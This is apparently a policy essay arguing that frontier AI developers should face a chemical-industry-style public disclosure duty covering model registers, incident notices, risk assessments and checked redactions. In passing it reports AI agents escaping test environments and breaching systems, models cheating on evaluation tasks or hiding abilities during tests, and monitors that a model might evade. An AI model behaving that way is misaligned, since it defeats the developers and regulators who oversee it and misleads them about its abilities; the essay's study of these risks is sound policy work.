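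The known incident counts do not support the worry some people have that a wider duty would overwhelm the agencies with reports. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, across several developers, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control are a different count, but a small office could read that many reports too, and they are far fewer than EPA received in the first year of the Toxics Release Inventory.

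The worry is more justified if "near miss" covers every time a model cheats. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a rule covering all of that would produce more reports than anyone would read. They suggest letting the regulator adjust the definition as it learns, and accepting a brief notice first with details later, and periodic summaries of less urgent events. An escape from a test environment is rare enough to report each time, and a faked test result could go in the summary.

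The objection that reporting would discourage testing is harder to answer. OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out how dangerous its models were, which the public wants developers to do. If each escape during a test leads to a report, and the report to a lawsuit, a company may test less or look less closely at the results. The most quoted figure in Bonta's case, the 80 incidents, came from OpenAI, so a competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

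Arnold and Llerena propose a minimum standard for testing, so that a company cannot avoid reports by skipping the tests that might produce them. Kara's safe harbor would deal with the lawsuits, but it would have to be narrow, because a company that could escape all liability by reporting would have little reason to prevent the next breach. Barring the report from use as evidence, while letting the state prove negligence in other ways, would keep most of the benefit.

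Voluntary reporting also discourages candour. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained in a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that California's lawsuit singles out his company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He has an interest in saying so, but as long as reporting is optional, the developers that disclose the most will also attract the most investigators. Requiring all developers to report would remove this advantage of keeping quiet.

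## What a chemical-style disclosure duty for frontier AI would contain, and whether consent needs it

A disclosure law covering every frontier AI developer would have to specify exactly what each must report, as the 1986 chemical act did. Four of that act's duties have fairly close counterparts for AI.

| Chemical duty | Counterpart for frontier AI | What developers publish now | What they usually keep back |
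|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly inventory of the chemicals on a site | A register of every frontier model the company holds, including those only its staff use | Some details of the models they release | Most details of models in internal use |
| Notice of a release | Notice when a model escapes its limits or someone steals its weights, whether or not anyone is hurt | Some incidents, when the company chooses | Many near misses |
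| Worst-case scenario | An assessment, by a common method, of the harm the model could do if its safeguards failed | A safety framework and, from some companies, test results | Details that would let outsiders check or compare the results |
| Trade-secret claim | Redactions that the company justifies in writing to an official who holds the full text | Documents from which the company has removed passages on its own judgement | The removed passages |

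Much of the evidence on current practice comes from an annual survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, partly because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from fourteen. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for its 2024 model but not for its next one.

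The scores cover models that were current in May 2025, before California's disclosure law took effect, so some companies may do better now. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions. But IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, and a company with a frontier model has more to lose by answering.

### A register of models

A Tier II form lists a tank of chlorine even if the company never sells the gas, but California's transparency reports cover only released models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guesses in its essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months typically pass between when a new capability first appears and when it is announced. Even three months is long enough for a company to put a model to serious use.

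The most concrete list of what a register should contain comes from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They define an internally deployed model by its work. It counts if staff use it for tasks that shape the company's own AI research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. They propose fifteen questions about capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, and would give priority to four:

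1. Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in fields that matter, such as hacking?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The other questions include how long the models work without human direction, which uses the company forbids, who has access, and whether staff have tested the models' ability to fool their monitors. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal models are running and for how long, but gave this lower priority. That order makes sense for a regulator who already knows the company. It should be reversed for the public, because people cannot ask how a company supervises a model they don't know exists.

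Companies have several reasons to withhold this information. If a company disclosed an unreleased model, competitors would learn of the training run much earlier than they otherwise would, and if they learned that the company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they might hurry. Evidence that models work with little supervision could also bring criticism or an investigation. Charnock and colleagues propose addressing the commercial concerns by briefly delaying disclosure, publishing general summaries and giving regulators the details in confidence. They concede that nothing can remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but that is a weak reason for secrecy.

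They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. A developer could still understate the danger in its reports. Air monitors helped researchers check the Toxics Release Inventory. The nearest equivalent for AI is an assessment that METR published in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies took part voluntarily, and a disclosure law would need to make such access compulsory.

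### Notice of an incident

The simplest trigger for an incident notice, suggested by the Hugging Face breach, is a model entering a computer without permission. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, the EU AI Act defines "serious incidents" only with finished AI systems in mind, and lawmakers reused the definition without adapting it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for companies that sign it.

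An AI version of a chemical company's written follow-up notice would name the developer and describe what the model did, who might be affected and what they should do. The developer could leave out the technical flaw until it had fixed it. Fear of lawsuits is one reason developers don't publish such accounts now. Proposals for a narrow safe harbour for early reporting address that fear.

### From a worst-case distance to a risk assessment

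EPA's worst case ignores safety equipment that needs power or an operator. A developer could similarly report what its model can do with the safety filters off, next to the result with them on. Readers would then know how much the model's safety depends on the filters.

Few companies published anything close to this in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three showed how well their safety measures worked. None disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, although a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability. The researchers suggest that companies report more on capabilities than on risks because a high score on a useful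 task helps to sell a model, while a published danger may help someone sue.

The companies' safety frameworks are also weak evidence about risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Most said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate".

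The comparison is demanding because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. Stelling and colleagues also scored written commitments, so a company might behave better or worse than its score. But a company that combined the best commitments its competitors had already made would score 54 per cent, so the field's youth does not fully explain the low scores.

### Redactions that someone checks

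The trade-secret section of the 1986 act is the easiest part to copy. A developer that removed a passage would give the regulator the full text and a signed explanation. The public would see a description of the removed material, such as "results of tests on help with nerve agents, above the company's own danger threshold", and anyone could petition for the material's release. Each redaction should also have an expiry date.

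The security reasons for secrecy apply much more to some passages than to others. Charnock and colleagues separate the general training that shapes a model's behaviour from the monitors that catch violations. A company can describe the training without much danger, while a detailed account of a monitor could help someone evade it. Eight of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored described how they protect their weights against theft. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, though both had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

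Outside experts can use sensitive details without publishing them. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Such testing is valuable, but publishing a full list of the weaknesses might help attackers a great deal and would be of little use to residents.

### One unreleased model and three readers

Suppose a Californian developer finishes training a model in January. Its tests show the model can find unknown flaws in widely used hospital software and write programs to exploit them. The company does not release the model, but its engineers use it every day.

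Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a partial precedent. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), then used it widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. Anthropic also disclosed a significant leap in the model's hacking ability before releasing it, whereas the imagined developer discloses nothing.

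| Reader | What they learn under California's law | What they would learn under a chemical-style duty |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's head of computing | The company's general safety framework | That the model exists and staff are using it, that it can break into common hospital systems, and what precautions to take |
| State legislators | The framework and, from 2027, anonymous yearly summaries of reported incidents | The public information, and the full assessment in confidence if a committee asks |
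| The state's regulator | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | The full test results, the software affected, the protection of the weights, and the reasons for every redaction |

The head of computing could do more with a warning than most people beside the Bhopal plant could have done. She could isolate old machines, make backups and install patches as they arrived. The makers of the software would need to hear about the flaw first, because an early announcement would tell attackers where to look before any patch existed. A short delay in the announcement would be reasonable, provided the regulator could end it if the developer or the software company took too long.

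Legislators could hold a hearing on whether engineers should be using the model. With the fuller information, they could also ask how the company guards it. California's regulator would know the most but could not order the company to stop.

The announcement would also tell thieves which company's weights were worth stealing. The AI Futures Project thinks people exaggerate this risk, because China's government would probably learn of such a model anyway. It cites the Manhattan Project, which Stalin knew more about than Congress did. This argument is reasonable for a government with good spies, but it applies less well to criminal gangs. The announcement would help hospitals prepare but could also help those gangs, and the balance would depend on how well the company protected the weights.

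### Where the chemical analogy fails

The hospital in this example could be anywhere. A company can identify the people who live near its chlorine tank, and a district can appoint a committee, but distance doesn't show who is at risk from a model that someone can copy or reach over the internet. For some risks, it would be better to choose recipients by industry, sending notices about hacking to hospitals and power companies and notices about biological weapons to laboratories. The worst risks could affect everyone, including people in countries that have no say in Californian or European law.

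AI also lacks an agreed unit of hazard. State laws use the computing power used in training, which roughly measures how much a company spent on it. This misses the ability a model can gain by using more computing power on each problem after training. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom requested, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to be ready to change what the thresholds measure as well as where they are set. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would combine computing power with cost, test results, revenue and research spending.

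This weakness may matter less than it seems, since companies reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory's totals even though its unit was also crude. The danger is that AI developers will improve the reported number without reducing the hazard.

A duty to disclose must include a duty to test, because an AI developer, unlike most chemical companies, discovers much of what its product can do only after making it. Stelling and colleagues note that a model might still hide an ability during the tests. Most of the companies they reviewed scored near zero on looking for dangers the companies had not already thought of.

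For PFAS chemicals, unlike chlorine, only the manufacturer had good evidence of the hazard at first. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental regulation, recounts that DuPont's toxicologists saw signs around 1961 that PFAS harmed rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The analogy with AI is strongest for hazards of this kind, which nobody outside the company can look up. A right-to-know law that covered only publicly known hazards would have missed PFAS.

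Finally, AI changes much faster than a chemical plant. The same essay points out that small alterations can change a model's safety, whereas the physics of radiation stays the same. A form filed every March would often describe models the company had already replaced. Charnock and colleagues' 90-day rule is better, but it requires earlier reports only after a "significant" change, and the developer judges what is significant.

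### The argument from consent

These differences do not settle whether the public needs the information in order to consent. The claim that consent requires disclosure applies only where a company holds material facts that people cannot learn by other means. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI developers wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies had substantial private information about their systems' capabilities, safeguards and risks, and that the public could not count on all of them to share it voluntarily. They complained that the companies had only weak duties to inform governments and none to inform civil society. Since then, new laws have done far more to address the weak duties to governments than the lack of duties to civil society.

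The letter mainly asked companies not to punish employees who raise concerns, so it supports the factual part of the precondition claim more than the moral part. A second appeal comes closer to requiring public consent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could proceed safely and there was "strong public buy-in".

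Buy-in is a looser idea than informed consent, because people can support a project they know only from its advertising. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, about 48 per cent called themselves worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38 per cent optimistic or excited. These answers reflect the public mood, but none of the respondents could have been judging the private test results of an unreleased model. Public buy-in can justify a risk only if people know what the risk is.

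The AI Futures Project makes a similar demand without relying on consent. It wants companies to tell the public what their latest internal systems can do and to publish a "safety case" for public comment, explaining why they think they are not endangering people. It argues that a tiny group working in secret would make more mistakes and could gain too much power. The essay's author once thought openness would speed up a dangerous race between companies, but now expects them to race as hard as they can anyway. These arguments would justify disclosure even to someone who thinks public consent to technology is impossible.

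### Consent through representatives

Opponents of the precondition claim can reply that elected representatives routinely consent for the public, sometimes on secret evidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that fits this view. Developers would tell governments about their training runs and share risk assessments, incidents and safety measures with governments, other developers and independent experts. The general public is not among the recipients. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind, but their proposal goes further than most companies do now and would let people who understand the evidence exchange it freely.

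Representatives can judge some details in confidence. Voters do not need to read a test about nerve agents to accept or reject the risk it measures, but they need to know that their representatives have accepted a risk and roughly what it is. Otherwise they cannot object to it at the next election, and Shrader-Frechette's condition for letting representatives decide, an informed majority, is not met.

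Confidential briefing also depends on officials who can understand what they receive. Kolt and colleagues say these officials need, among other things, technical competence, independence and the authority to act, and admit that governments would take time to acquire these qualities. An elected legislature is unlikely to have all of them, and an expert agency that did would be unelected. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication expert quoted in the essay on forever chemicals, warns that an unresponsive manager of risk "is still a tyrant, even if he or she has better data".

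### Dangerous information and inattentive readers

A disclosure duty could not show the public everything, because some facts are too dangerous to publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), relevant evidence is often classified, and researchers who study how much AI helps people make weapons risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often measure help with a harmless procedure instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, so even the regulator may be looking at results from a substitute for the real test.

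This is a strong reason to withhold methods but a much weaker one to withhold conclusions. Transformer's article *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves warned that models were "on the cusp" of helping non-experts make biological weapons, while companies were becoming less transparent. If a company can safely publish such a warning when it chooses, a law can usually require one. The public version should also explain that the test used a harmless substitute, because that affects how much confidence people should have in the result.

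Disclosure can be a precondition for consent even though most people would never read the disclosures. Atlas's survey found that few residents had heard of the Toxics Release Inventory, and there is no reason to expect a register of AI models to be better known. It is enough for consent that some people read the documents for the rest, as Wan and colleagues did for their index.

AI tools are also making disclosures faster to read. For six companies, the same researchers had an AI agent and their own team both search for disclosures. On average, out of 100 questions per company, the agent found material the team had not found on thirteen and missed material on eight. It also returned irrelevant passages that only an expert could reject. Such tools may help a local newspaper or a patients' group use documents that would once have taken weeks to work through, as long as the company has published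 some.

### Disclosure without power to refuse

The most serious objection to a disclosure law is that it may legitimise the risk it describes, which critics sometimes call transparency washing. A company publishes a long document, officials note that it has complied, and the public is told it has been informed, although nobody had a chance to refuse. Current practice gives this objection some support. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five fell in the middle of the index. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one.

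Secrecy would not give the public any more power to refuse, and publication has helped people gain power they lacked. The first inventory figures, for example, contributed to new limits on toxic air pollution in 1990. The charge still holds against anyone who treats a published report as consent, as a company's lawyers may. The precondition claim is only that disclosure is necessary for consent, so the charge does not apply to it.

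A law could reduce the danger by separating the assessment of a harm from the decision about what to do, which developers now tend to combine. American chemical regulators learned to separate them after a 1983 National Academy of Sciences study, known as the Red Book, drew the distinction. An AI developer typically chooses its own tests and the score at which it will go ahead. If it had to state how much risk it accepts and who made that choice, voters and legislators would have a specific decision to dispute, though they would still need a body able to overturn it.

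### What the public needs and what only officials need

The public can give informed consent without seeing everything in the regulator's file. The division below is based on whether a fact could change a reasonable person's mind about the risk, and whether publishing it would itself create a risk.

| Information | Who needs it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists, who made it and what the company uses it for | The public | People cannot object to a model they have never heard of |
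| The serious harms it could do, and how sure the company is | The public | This is the risk they would be accepting |
| Incidents and near misses, with the company's name | The public, with technical details delayed until any repair | They show whether the precautions work |
| The level of risk the company accepts, and who decided | The public | Voters can dispute a decision only if they know about it |
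| Test questions, transcripts and methods of attack | Officials and vetted experts | They need these to check the results, but so would an attacker |
| Details of the monitors and of how the company guards the weights | Officials and vetted experts | Publication could help a thief, or a model trying to escape supervision |
| Computing power and training methods | Officials | The figures help decide which laws apply and are valuable to competitors |

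Human review of changes to training systems is a borderline case for public disclosure. Charnock and colleagues think there is little downside to reporting the share of changes that humans review, while data on the defects found may belong in private reports. The public should see at least the share, because people would easily understand that a fall from 90% to 10% meant the company was trusting its models with much more of its own work.

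The public can rely on what it is told only if officials receive fuller information to check it against. A hospital director can rely on a one-paragraph summary of a model's hacking ability only if someone independent has compared it with the full results. California's law doesn't require that comparison, so a misleading summary could secure her agreement as easily as an accurate one.
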